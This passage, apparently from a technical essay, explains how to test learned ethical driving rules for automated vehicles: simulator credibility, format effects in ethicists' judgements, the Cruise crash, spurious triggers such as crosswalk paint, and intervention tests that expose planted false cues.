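Validators should also measure how often the simulated traffic collides without the rule. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) reports collision rates of 24% to 37% for six earlier models on nuPlan scenes, and 8% for its own model. At such rates, a few collisions caused by the rule would be hard to notice. The paper suggests that part of the cause is the training data, which reduce a scene to boxes and lines. A driver who slows at a blind corner is responding to a blocked view that no box records, so the model learns to slow down without learning to connect slowing with the blocked view.

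Some models let the tester adjust how road users behave, which would be useful for simulating a more or less patient lorry driver, but the setting may not do what its name suggests. When Lu and colleagues set an early version of their model to produce slower driving, 76% of the road users stalled. The final version kept 95% of the recorded speed.

### ISO/PAS 34506:2026

Until recently there was no international method for judging whether a simulator deserves trust. WMG, University of Warwick's *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (2023) recommended creating one, and researchers from the same university and Transport Canada then led the work on ISO/PAS 34506. ISO (2026) gives its publication date as 7 October 2026, and the project's leaders announced it in early November. ("PAS" stands for Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full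 standard.)

The document sets out criteria and procedures for qualifying a "virtual test environment" in both open-loop and closed-loop use. According to an earlier draft summary from ISO, the term includes tests run entirely in software and tests in which real components or a whole real vehicle interact with a simulated scene.

Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* lists three levels of qualification: the performance of the simulation environment, the process of developing it, and its usage. For the give-way rule, performance would include whether the simulated car stops where the real one does. Process might include whether the developers tracked software changes and repeated their checks after each one. Usage covers whether testers use the simulator only for purposes it suits. A tester could still misuse a simulator that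 does well on performance and process, for example by studying pedestrians' reactions in a program built to study brakes.

The standard does not cover validating individual models, such as those of sensors or vehicle dynamics, or evaluating the driving system itself. Someone still has to check the pedestrian model, and qualifying the simulator does not show that the rule is good. Manufacturers can use a qualification to support their evidence under UN Regulation No. 185, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements.

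### What the judges saw

A further problem with ethical rules is that the people whose judgement sets the standard did not see the scene as the car does. The Moral Machine showed drawings, GenEth's ethicists answered written questions, and participants in the Reasonable Crowd study watched simulated videos. If the format changes how people judge a situation, a rule can agree with the answers given in one format and contradict those given in another.

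*Goodness behind a wheel* tested this with 457 professional ethicists. About half read descriptions of the drives to school and to the animal hospital, and the others watched computer-generated clips of the same drives. Everyone rated the driver's conduct from 1 to 10.

| Difference in the average rating | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Good character compared with bad | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| Obeying the traffic rule compared with breaking it | −1.37 | +1.66 |
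| Good outcome compared with bad | +1.97 | +0.13 |

A program trained on the text ratings would rate conduct as more acceptable when it breaks the traffic rule, while one trained on the video ratings would rate it as less acceptable. Averaging the two groups would hide this difference, because the combined effect of obeying the rule is only 0.14 points.

The format may not be the whole explanation. In the earlier study by Pflanzer and colleagues, philosophers read almost the same texts, and obeying the rules raised their ratings. The researchers have no compelling explanation for the reversal, but they suggest that readers may have seen the violations as minor, or imagined circumstances that excused them. They also note that the clips began with striking scenes of cruelty by the bad drivers, which may have distracted from the outcome.

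Choices about whose life to spare seem less sensitive to the format. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) had 178 people, mostly students, choose which of two obstacles a car should avoid. The scenes ranged from plain text on a screen to a realistic street in virtual reality. In every format people favoured the young, saving children in about 90% of cases and elderly people in about 10%.

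There were two exceptions. When people had only 1.2 to 1.6 seconds to answer, age mattered less, perhaps because they made more mistakes. In one of the two experiments, elderly people fared better in the realistic scenes than in text. Some participants said they needed longer to recognise the elderly figures, so the difference may have come from how the figures were drawn rather than from participants' values.

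Answers to other dilemmas are much less stable. *Virtual Morality* used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a man to his death would save several others. 10% of those who read about it found pushing acceptable, but 63% of those in virtual reality pushed. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* describes an experiment on the related dilemma of diverting a runaway trolley. About 90% of people in virtual reality chose to sacrifice one person for five, which is similar to the share among people who read the dilemma. The paper also cites studies that found a difference between reading and virtual reality.

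For everyday rules, then, it is unsafe to assume that the format makes no difference. Text and video also differ in what they require people to judge. Someone who reads "a woman is waiting to cross" is told that the predicate *PedestrianWaiting* is true, whereas someone watching a video has to judge from her posture whether she is waiting. Text is therefore better for finding out what people think the car should do once the facts are clear, and video is better for finding out whether they would recognise those facts.

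A tester can measure the effect by showing the same scenes in both formats to separate groups. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two percentages is about 20 points, so the test can detect only a large effect. A 10-point margin takes about 190 people in each group. If the majority answer changes with the format, that scene should not serve as a test case until someone finds out why.

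### Matching the simulator with the road

To find out where a simulator is credible, the tester runs the same cases in it and on a test track. The cases should include ordinary scenes and scenes near the rule's thresholds, and the tester should decide beforehand how much difference between simulator and track results is acceptable. Repeating some of the track runs shows how much the results vary when the case stays the same.

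Comparing only the car's movements is not enough. Suppose the simulator misplaces the car by 1 metre. If the woman is 40 metres away, the rule fires in both versions. If she is 25.5 metres away on the track and 24.5 in the simulator, it fires only on the track. The tester therefore has to compare the firings too. In an invented set of 60 matched scenes, the results might be:

| | Fires in the simulator | Does not fire in the simulator |
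|---|---|---|
| Fires on the track | 34 | 5 |
| Does not fire on the track | 1 | 20 |

The simulator and the track agree in 54 of the 60 scenes, or 90%, but the simulator misses five of the 39 real firings. If all five misses occurred with the woman 22 to 28 metres away, the simulator is unsuitable for that range until someone corrects it. Even if all 60 scenes had matched, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 4.9%.

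To learn how pedestrians respond to a hesitating car, the tester needs recordings of real crossings in which a car slowed down, because a dummy on a track cannot show this. Suppose 70 of 100 real pedestrians step out within two seconds of the car slowing, but 95 of 100 simulated ones do. The simulator then underestimates how long cars and pedestrians wait for each other, and how often a driver gives up and moves off just as the pedestrian starts to cross.

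The tester should then write down the limits within which simulator results count as evidence. For the give-way rule, the tester might accept results for single adults waiting in daylight on a dry road, at speeds up to 40 km/h, but exclude distances between 22 and 28 metres, lorries closer than 10 metres, pedestrians' reactions to hesitation, and any estimate of how often failures occur. Outside those limits, a simulated success should not count in the rule's favour, though a simulated failure is still a good reason to try the scene on the track.

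## Why a rule can pass every test and still respond to the wrong feature

A rule can be right in nearly every recording, simulation and track test because it responds to a feature that accompanied the right action in the data but gives no reason for that action. Such a feature is called a spurious trigger.

### A rule that fires on the paint

Suppose a program learns from 1,000 recorded scenes in which the car could always stop comfortably. A pedestrian is waiting in 200 of them, and drivers slow down in exactly those 200.

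| | Pedestrian waiting, driver slows | Nobody waiting, driver does not slow |
|---|---|---|
| Painted crossing | 196 | 4 |
| No painted crossing | 4 | 796 |

The program might return "if there is a painted crossing ahead, slow down" instead of the give-way rule. This paint rule is right in 992 of the 1,000 scenes, or 99.2%. It fires in 200 scenes and is correct in 98% of them. But a car following it would not slow down for any of the four pedestrians who wait away from a painted crossing.

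Only eight scenes are evidence against the paint rule, and a random test of 100 scenes from the same traffic has a 45% chance of including none like them. If paint and pedestrians always appeared together, the paint rule and the give-way rule would give the same verdict in every recorded case, and no amount of such data could distinguish them.

The difference matters when the car drives somewhere else. In another town, 1,000 scenes might include 200 waiting pedestrians, only half of them at crossings, and 200 empty crossings. The paint rule would be wrong in 300 of those scenes, including 100 where it would miss a waiting pedestrian.

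### Faults that look similar

| Fault | Example | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious trigger | The car gives way at painted crossings, whether or not anyone is waiting | A rule that responds to the pedestrian |
| Perception error | The rule responds to pedestrians, but the camera misses one in the dark | Better sensing |
| Imperfect proxy | The rule treats anyone facing the road at the kerb as waiting to cross, and some are waiting for a bus | Better evidence of what the person wants |
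| Missing exception | The car gives way while a police officer is waving it on | Another condition |
| Bad norm | The rule tells the car to give way only to adults | A decision about what is right |

Better sensing does not remove a spurious trigger, since the car may already see the crosswalk paint clearly. A spurious trigger is hardest to distinguish from an imperfect proxy, because people are more likely to cross where there is paint, and a careful driver watches for them there. But a proxy should stop mattering once the car has better evidence. If the car can plainly see that nobody is waiting and the rule still makes it stop, the rule is responding to the paint itself.

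One crash can involve several of these faults. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software decided whether to pull over or stay put partly by where the impact had occurred. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, reached the same conclusion. It also found that a map error had contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

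On this account, the car applied a sound rule to a wrong reading of where the impact occurred. The place of impact is a good reason for choosing one response over the other, so it was not a spurious trigger. Cruise's remedy is consistent with this account, since the company changed the collision detection software and reported that the new version would have kept the car still. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the US vehicle safety regulator's investigation, repeats Cruise's description of the defect.

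Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the rule was also at fault. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, although it had just lost track of a pedestrian. Koopman thinks it should have needed approval from remote staff first. I find this persuasive, because a rule that moves a car after a collision should apply only if nobody is underneath the car, however reliable the impact sensors are.

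Koopman also questions the car's driving before the crash. It had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian crossed its lane, because it predicted she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Cruise called the first impact unavoidable, but Koopman cites Exponent's finding that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she re-entered its lane.

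### Seeing a crossing and painting one

In the 1,000 scenes, drivers slowed in 98% of those with a painted crossing and 0.5% of those without. An observer who sees a crossing can use these figures to predict whether drivers will slow, but not to predict the effect of painting a new crossing and changing nothing else. The drivers in this example respond only to pedestrians, so new paint would not affect them.

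The paint predicts slowing because busy streets have more painted crossings and more people on foot, and drivers slow for the people. How busy the street is is therefore a confounder, a feature of the context that influences both the paint and the slowing. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives an example from air travel. Ticket prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a program that learns from sales records may wrongly predict that raising prices will sell more tickets.

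Causal theory writes the observed share as P(slow | crossing), and the share after someone sets the feature as P(slow | do(crossing)). The adjustment formula calculates the second from recordings:

P(*Y* | do(*S* = *s*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *S* = *s*, *Z* = *z*) × P(*Z* = *z*), summed over all values *z*

Here *S* is whether there is a crossing, *Y* is whether the driver slows, and *Z* is whether a pedestrian is waiting. The formula takes the share of drivers who slow with and without a pedestrian, and weights each by how common that situation is in all 1,000 scenes, not just in those with a crossing:

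P(slow | do(crossing)) = (196/196) × 0.2 + (0/4) × 0.8 = 0.2

P(slow | do(no crossing)) = (4/4) × 0.2 + (0/796) × 0.8 = 0.2

The paint therefore makes no difference. The same calculation for the pedestrian, with the crossing as *Z*, gives 100% when someone is waiting and 0% when nobody is.

The formula works only if *Z* accounts for every way context links the feature to the action. If the council puts speed cameras near crossings and the recordings don't show them, paint will still seem to slow drivers down. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a driving network and has to approximate the unrecorded context from groups of similar scenes.

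*Z* must also not be a result of the feature. A new crossing may attract pedestrians, and the figure of 0.2 leaves out any slowing caused by the extra pedestrians. This is not a problem when testing a rule, because the tester wants to know whether the paint matters when the pedestrians stay the same.

Finally, the data must contain every combination. If paint and pedestrians always coincide, the formula contains 0/0 and gives no answer. Even in the example, it relies on only four pedestrians who waited away from a crossing. Drivers did not ignore any of the four, but by the bound for records without errors, they could still ignore up to 53% of such people.

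### "It is accurate on unseen data, so it uses the right feature"

This argument is tempting because accuracy on held-out data is the usual evidence that a program has learned something general. It has three premises:

1. The rule gives the right verdict in nearly all held-out scenes.
2. The held-out scenes are typical of those the car will meet.
3. A rule that used the wrong feature would be wrong in many typical scenes.
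4. Therefore the rule uses the right feature.

Testers can establish the first premise by counting, and strictly separating training data from test data supports the second. The third is false, since the paint rule is right in 99.2% of typical scenes. Held-out data expose a rule that has memorised particular encounters, but the link between paint and pedestrians is a real pattern in the traffic, so it also holds on new drives. Testing in a new city helps only if that link is weaker there.

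An average of 99.2% doesn't establish that the rule is good enough, because it doesn't show where the errors fall. Every day, cars using the rule would ignore someone who lives on a street without a crossing.

### The brake light

The second premise can also fail, because a car's own decisions change the situations it encounters. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive by copying a person. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered.

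The light is on in nearly every frame in which the driver is braking, so the first network can predict the recordings well by learning to brake when the light is on. It fails on the road because the light comes on only after the car has started to brake. The second network drives well because it cannot see the light and has to learn from the pedestrian ahead.

That example was only an illustration; the experiments used a toy car on a hill, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. In one version of each task, the network could also see the demonstrator's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. The networks made almost no errors on held-out demonstrations, with or without this information. In Pong, the network that saw the number predicted held-out moves better but played worse.

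For driving, de Haan and colleagues reprinted results from an earlier study set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V:

| Network's input | Held-out error (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's past path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without it | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied widely, by ±5.7 and ±2.6, so they are weak evidence on their own. But the network that did worse on held-out data did better on all three driving measures.

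As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of the features, then found the right subset by letting the network act or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, but the method does not try each one separately. In the two simplest tasks, it identified the true causes after tens of trials. The researchers had not yet tried it on realistic driving.

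*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls this problem a standing hazard of imitation learning. It reports that some researchers attribute the problem to the model's confusion about causes, and others to small errors that lead the model into situations missing from the demonstrations. In either case, testing on held-out recordings will not reveal the fault.

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, hid parts of accident videos from vision-language driving models. People changed their decisions mainly when the object that caused the accident was hidden. One model changed its decision in 45.7% of cases when that object was hidden, 45.7% when an irrelevant object was hidden, and 45.8% when part of the background was hidden. The model may also be unstable, since hiding background should rarely change a decision.

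### What to look for in ethical rules

Testers should look for rules that respond to scenery, such as paint, and for rules that treat an effect as a cause. In recorded traffic, a vehicle often slows because the driver in front is giving way. A program could learn from this to give way if the vehicle behind is slowing, and the car would then wait for that vehicle to brake before giving way.

A rule may also copy the car's past actions. In a minute of driving recorded at 20 frames a second, with three seconds of continuous braking in the middle, a rule that repeats the action from the previous frame is wrong only when the braking starts and when it ends. It is right in 1,198 of 1,200 frames, or 99.8%. But if the rule controls a car that is not yet braking, the car will never brake. A similar fault, the inertia problem, keeps a stopped car from moving off, because stopped cars in the recordings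 were usually still stopped a moment later.

Stand-ins for age, race or disability are harder to notice. Walking speed can stand in for age, and "walking towards the kerb" leaves out people in wheelchairs. Location can stand in for race. Suppose recorded drivers usually stopped for pedestrians in the city centre but seldom in an outer district, and the learned rule gives way only in the centre. If 80% of one ethnic group's crossings are in the centre and 30% of another's, the car gives way to the first group 80% of the time and to the second 30%. The rule never mentions race, so checking its wording for banned personal features would find nothing. If the drivers stopped less often in the outer district because of people's race, the rule also contains a bad norm that the stand-in hides.

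Raters' habits can also affect a rule. If raters notice pedestrians more easily in sunny clips, they will more often say that the car should give way there, and a program may add "the road is dry" as a condition. More answers from the same raters would only strengthen the pattern. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which programs learned goals from people's choices between pairs of movements. The programs picked up the wrong features even with a large number of choices.

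### Can people simply read the rule?

Readable rules can make this kind of fault easier to spot, but only if their predicates mean what their names suggest. Anyone who reads "if there is a painted crossing ahead, slow down" can see what is wrong with it, whereas the same fault in a neural network could go unnoticed for years.

In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) explain how a predicate's name can fail to match what a network has learned to detect. Suppose a car has the rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop". A network computes the two predicates from camera images, but it is trained only on whether the car should have stopped. Since both require stopping, the network can report a red light whenever a pedestrian appears, and every decision will still be correct. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) points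 out that this can happen even with an exhaustive training set.

The fault becomes dangerous when someone changes the rules. Marconato and colleagues add an exception that lets a car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. The network mistakes a pedestrian for a red light, so the car drives at the person. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) reports that such shortcuts also corrupt explanations obtained after training, which puts rules extracted from a trained network at risk.

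*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) compared methods on real driving images, using six predicates and a decision to stop or go. All the methods made the right decision in about 77% of cases, but their F1 scores for the predicates ranged from 0.28 to 0.36. An altered version of the paper's own method scored only 0.11 on the predicates, yet its decisions were just as accurate. Accurate decisions are therefore almost no evidence that a method identifies the predicates correctly. Not all of the predicate errors are shortcuts, however, because a network trained directly on predicate labels still scored only 0.46.

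Labelling a few examples of each predicate may help. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) raised the F1 score from 0.04 to 0.96 on a puzzle with handwritten digits, using one labelled image per digit. On driving images, 126 labelled examples raised it only from 0.08 to 0.16, and the results varied by about 0.15 between runs.

The risk to the give-way rule varies by predicate. The car calculates *CanStopComfortably* from its speed and distance with a written formula, so anyone can check what it means. *PedestrianWaiting* needs a network that has learned what waiting looks like. If 98% of the network's labelled examples show somebody at a painted crossing, it may learn to recognise the paint instead. The give-way rule would then be written correctly, but the car would still drive past people who wait anywhere else.

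## Tests that expose spurious triggers

Painted crossings and waiting pedestrians nearly always appear together in recorded traffic, so the tester has to separate them deliberately. An intervention test changes one feature of a scene, keeps the rest fixed and checks whether the rule's output changes as it should.

The rule "if there is a painted crossing ahead, slow down" has a 45% chance of passing a random test of 100 recorded scenes. But adding or removing the paint changes the rule's output in any scene, so a single edited scene reveals the fault.

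### Changing one feature at a time

| Test | Example for the give-way rule | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a feature that should not matter | Erase the paint where a pedestrian is waiting | The rule still fires |
| Remove a feature that should matter | Erase the pedestrian and leave the paint | The rule stops firing |
| Insert an irrelevant feature | Put a mailbox beside an empty road | The rule does not fire |
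| Compare environments | Use a town where most people cross away from the paint | The rule is about as accurate as before |
| Plant a false cue | Add a blue square to the training scenes in which drivers slow | The learned rule ignores the square, or the tests reveal that it doesn't |

A tester who only removes irrelevant features may pass a rule that never fires, since no deletion can change its verdict. Removing the pedestrian exposes that rule, because its verdict stays the same when it should change. The tester therefore has to count both unwanted changes and missing ones.

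With a readable rule, a program can switch each condition on and off directly. The give-way rule has two conditions, that a pedestrian is waiting and that the car can stop comfortably, so the program can compare the rule's verdict with and without paint in all four combinations. If paint never changes the verdict, this proves that the rule as written does not depend on it. If someone had added "and there is a painted crossing", the verdict would differ when both original conditions hold.

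The proof does not cover the network behind *PedestrianWaiting*, which may also respond to paint. The tester has to check that network with images, for example by erasing the stripes in front of a waiting woman and comparing the predicate's value before and after. If the network still detects the pedestrian in every one of 299 independent pairs of images, the tester can be 95% confident that erasing the paint hides at most 1% of such pedestrians. Most of the methods below were developed for neural planners (networks that choose the car's path), but here they are mainly useful for testing this perception step.

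Edited images can mislead because the network may react to traces of the editing. Testers can control for this by also editing an equally large patch of empty road. On a test track, they can cover the crosswalk paint with a mat instead. The pedestrian should also be clearly waiting to cross, because when their posture is ambiguous, the paint is legitimate evidence of whether they want to cross.

Deciding which features should not matter requires a legal or ethical judgement. For example, if local law gave pedestrians priority only at painted crossings, the paint would be a reason to stop.

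### Deleting other road users

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five people label which road users influenced the self-driving car in each 20-second Waymo recording. The researchers counted a road user as causal if any of the five chose it, because they preferred keeping an irrelevant road user to deleting a relevant one. On average, 13% of road users were causal. Of these, 24% were chosen by only one labeller, so people often disagreed about what mattered.

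The researchers then deleted everyone else and had several networks predict the car's path. For one network, MultiPath++, the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because large changes in both directions partly cancelled out. The error fell in 43% of scenes, and the typical change in a scene, ignoring its direction, was 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original error. Across all the networks, the typical change ranged from 25% to 38% of the original error. A tester who compares only average errors before and after a deletion can therefore miss most of the effect.

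Some of the change may have occurred because the edited scenes were emptier than those in the training data. When the researchers deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were causal ones, the typical change fell from 0.131 to 0.051 metres, averaged across the networks. Deleting the causal ones changed the error by 0.145 metres. The networks responded more to the causal road users, but they also responded to the irrelevant ones.

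Deleting one road user at a time avoids empty scenes but misses shared causes. If two pedestrians are waiting, the give-way rule still fires after the tester deletes either of them, so neither seems to matter. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, solves this problem. To calculate it, the tester adds the road users in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes. The first pedestrian added makes the rule fire and the second changes nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a value of ½. With 20 road users, the tester would have to check over a million possible groups, so programs use a random sample of orders instead.

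*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) used Shapley values to measure how individual surrounding road users affected recent networks' predictions of vehicles' paths. A few road users improved the predictions, many made them worse, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The influence of individual road users also varied between training runs of the same network, so a developer who retrains a network has to repeat the test.

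These values measure whether a road user helps to predict what happened, not whether that road user gives a reason to act. If the recorded driver ignored a waiting woman, a network that takes her into account may predict the driver's path less accurately.

Simulation can replace human labels, because the tester can rerun a scene without a particular road user. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) uses such counterfactual simulations to build a diagnostic dataset. The accuracy of the labels depends on how realistically the simulated drivers react.

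### CADET's audit of a finished planner

*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates from the geometry of a scene which objects could matter. The method needs no human labels or retraining. It deletes one object at a time from the planner's internal description of the scene and measures how far the planned path moves. An object's influence, *I*, is that distance divided by the largest such movement for any object in the scene, so it lies between 0 and 1.

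A second number measures physical relevance:

*ρ* = *c* × max(*π*, *τ*) × *ω*

Here *c* is the software's confidence that it has detected the object, and *π* is how much the object or its predicted movement overlaps the strip of road the car will use. The urgency *τ* is 1 minus the ratio of the time to collision to a fixed maximum, or 0 if the object is not going to collide with the car. The weight *ω* depends on the class of object and can be higher for pedestrians and cyclists.

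An object is suspicious if it has a lot of influence but little physical relevance:

score = *I* × (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *λσ*)

The last factor raises the score of objects whose influence varies between environments, such as sun and rain. *σ* is the amount of variation and *λ* is the weight given to it. CADET flags an object that scores above 0.5 unless its physical relevance is 0.6 or more.

To test the method, Guo and colleagues simulated 400 scenes with a simple planner that had two planted faults. It braked for mailboxes in all weather and for billboards in sunshine. Mailboxes had an average influence of 0.84 and a relevance of 0.06. Without the last factor, the score is 0.84 × (1 − 0.06) = 0.79, so CADET flags a typical mailbox. Vehicles in or entering the car's path had an influence of 0.76, but their relevance of 0.78 kept them from being flagged.

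| What the method uses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence alone | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Physical relevance alone | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Variation between environments alone | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| CADET's combination | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Tests using only influence also flagged real hazards, and tests using only physical relevance flagged trees that the planner ignored. Combining the two criteria worked well, but the simulated scenes favored this approach because most of the objects in the planted faults were outside the car's path. CADET's F1 ranged from 0.61 to 0.96 across four versions of the planner and was lowest for the version that relied least on the false cues.

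Guo and colleagues also audited SparseDrive, a publicly available neural planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes. Agents (other road users and objects) with high physical relevance had an average influence of 0.046, compared with 0.005 for those with low relevance, a ratio of 9.5. The researchers had no labels for these agents and grouped them by CADET's own relevance score. The ratio therefore shows that SparseDrive reacts mainly to agents in or near its path, but it does not show that the other agents were bad reasons to change the plan.

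The most influential low-relevance agent in each frame moved the path by 0.048 on average, about as much as a typical high-relevance agent. This comparison exaggerates the problem because it sets the largest of roughly 40 values per frame against an average.

When the researchers masked the flagged agents, the average distance between the planned and recorded paths rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. They conclude from this small change that the usual error measure does not capture what a planner relies on. But the flagged agents may have had little effect on SparseDrive's path, in which case no measure of the path would have changed much. False cues can have a large effect in other planners. In one of the simulated scenes, masking three irrelevant objects increased the planned distance from 23.0 to 35.9 metres, because the planner had been braking unnecessarily.

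### A repair that passes its own test

Guo and colleagues warn against choosing a test's targets with the same score that guides the repair. If a developer masks objects with low physical relevance and then tests the repair by deleting those objects, the plan will not change, because the planner already cannot see them. Guo and colleagues show that such a repair gets a perfect stability score of 1.00 by construction, even if the relevance score is wrong.

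One alternative is to insert a new irrelevant object. On this test, CADET's repair raised the simulated planner's stability from 0.82 to 0.97. For the planner that relied most on false cues, the repair scored 0.99 on the circular test and 0.92 on the insertion test. The researchers had no independent labels for nuScenes, so they had to use the circular test. They describe the small improvement there, from 0.887 to 0.896, as an upper limit.

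A bad repair can also score well on stability. Masking every object with low physical relevance scored 0.99 on the insertion test, but it hid 67% of all objects, most of which the planner had never relied on.

A tester can make the same mistake with a learned rule. Suppose a developer tries to stop crosswalk paint from affecting *PedestrianWaiting* by blanking out white stripes before the image reaches the network. If the tester uses the same stripe detector to choose which paint to erase, the repair will always pass. The tester should instead use worn or yellow paint that the detector may miss, and other things found at crossings, such as flashing beacons.

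### The school bus on the other side

CADET treats an object as relevant only if it is in the car's way or about to be. Suppose a school bus has stopped on the opposite side of the road to let children off. It is stationary and outside the car's path, so *π* and *τ* are both 0, and so is its relevance, *ρ*. Giving buses a higher class weight would not help, because the relevance formula multiplies that weight by zero. If the planner stops mainly because of the bus, the bus has an influence of 1 and a score of at least 1. CADET would flag the bus, and the repair would hide it from the planner.

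But the bus is a good reason to stop, because a child may run out from behind it. The planner cannot react to a child it has not yet detected, so the bus may be its only warning.

The formula has the same problem with the woman at the kerb. In the simulated scenes, objects inserted more than 3.5 metres to the side had a physical relevance of 0. If she stands still 4 metres to the side, CADET would give her the same score as a mailbox, because she will stay where she is if the car drives on and there will be no collision. But the give-way rule requires the car to stop because she has priority, and a score based on collisions cannot represent that.

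A developer could add a third term to the maximum, with a value of 1 for any object that gives the car a legal or ethical reason to act, such as a waiting pedestrian or a stopped school bus. But somebody would have to list those objects, and the score would no longer come from physics alone. CADET is therefore useful for finding objects to examine, but a person should decide whether each one gives the car a reason to act before anyone masks it.

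### Comparing environments

In a town where many people cross away from the crosswalk paint, the paint rule may be wrong in 30% of scenes, so even a test of 100 scenes should find about 30 errors. A tester without a second town can do something similar by selecting scenes from the original recordings. Paint and a pedestrian can each be present or absent, so choosing four scenes for each combination gives 16, and the paint rule is right in only eight of them.

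In CADET's simulated scenes, the planner braked for mailboxes in sun, in rain and at night, so comparing these conditions could not expose the fault. The comparison also flagged pedestrians, because the planner was sensibly more careful about them at night. Testers therefore need environments that differ in the link they suspect. If a rule behaves differently in two environments, an intervention test can show whether the suspected feature is responsible.

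Tang and colleagues describe a fault much like the paint rule. If other vehicles brake mostly at intersections, a planner may learn to slow down at every intersection, even an empty one, and react too late to vehicles braking elsewhere. CausalVAD is their attempt to remove such links by retraining. They compared it with the original planner on straight driving, which makes up about 75% of nuScenes, and on turns:

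| Planner | Average error, straight | Average error, turning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 m | 1.07 m |
| CausalVAD | 0.55 m | 0.69 m |

The gap shrank from 0.32 to 0.14 metres, as would be expected if CausalVAD relies less on the habit of driving straight. But turns are also harder to plan, and CausalVAD was better at both turns and straight driving, so the comparison does not show why the gap shrank.

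Tang and colleagues also gave the planners false speed readings. When the reading was zero, the original planner's error rose from 0.74 to 6.94 metres and CausalVAD's from 0.54 to 4.80. CausalVAD's error rose by fewer metres, but both errors became about nine times as large. It is doubtful that this tests for a spurious trigger. A car needs to know its speed to work out whether it can stop comfortably, so its plan should change when the reading does.

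### Planting a false cue

False cues in recorded traffic aren't labeled, so testers can plant one and check whether their methods find it. For a rule learner, a tester could add a meaningless predicate, *BlueSquare*, that is true in 98% of the scenes where drivers slow and 1% of the others. If the learned rule contains *BlueSquare*, the learner is vulnerable to false cues. If the predicate affects a network's verdicts and the intervention tests don't detect the effect, the tests are too weak. Repeating the experiment with weaker correlations shows how strong a false cue has to be before the tests detect it. Even if the tests detect all of 20 independently planted cues, the 95% upper confidence bound on their miss rate for cues of that kind is 14%.

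In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) added the player's previous action to 15 Atari games, the same cue that de Haan and colleagues used. They also recorded where human players looked and trained a network to focus on the same places. On average, this network scored 27% higher than one trained by plain imitation when the cue was present, and 13% higher when it was absent.

| Game | Training | Score without the cue | Score with the cue | Loss |
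|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | Plain imitation | 8,646 | 3,597 | 58% |
| Qbert | GABRIL | 9,306 | 5,840 | 37% |
| Demon Attack | Plain imitation | 734 | 263 | 64% |
| Demon Attack | GABRIL | 1,123 | 437 | 61% |

Using the players' gaze gave considerable protection in Qbert and hardly any in Demon Attack. The researchers also tested GABRIL in a driving simulator, but without a planted cue.

In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) planted cues in driving images. A red circle along the top of the image acted as a brake light, and arrows showed the steering direction. The researchers used a vision-language model instead of eye tracking to choose the objects that mattered, and trained the driving network to focus on those. With the icons, the network's driving score fell from 62% to 45% on routes it had trained on, and from 30% to 27% on new ones, though the smaller fall is within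 the margin of error. AutoFocus-IL did better than the alternatives in every condition, but the drop on familiar routes suggests that it still partly relied on the icons.

Both methods need someone or something to decide what matters, and that decision can introduce a bad norm. Gong and colleagues argue, for example, that a pedestrian walking on the sidewalk should not affect the driving system. A network trained on that principle could learn to ignore a woman waiting at the kerb. Eye tracking would have a similar effect if the recorded drivers seldom looked at the kerb.

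Planted cues also tend to be simpler than natural ones. An icon occupies one place in the image, but a network might respond to a combination of shopfronts, parked cars and paving that is common near crossings. CADET examines objects one at a time, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a dependence on many objects that each have a small effect.

### Do models that identify causes drive better?

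Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tested whether driving models can identify what makes a car behave as it does. They made a causal scene graph for each scene, which is a diagram linking the car to the things that affect it. These include traffic lights, signs and crossings as well as other road users. Everything visible has one of three labels:

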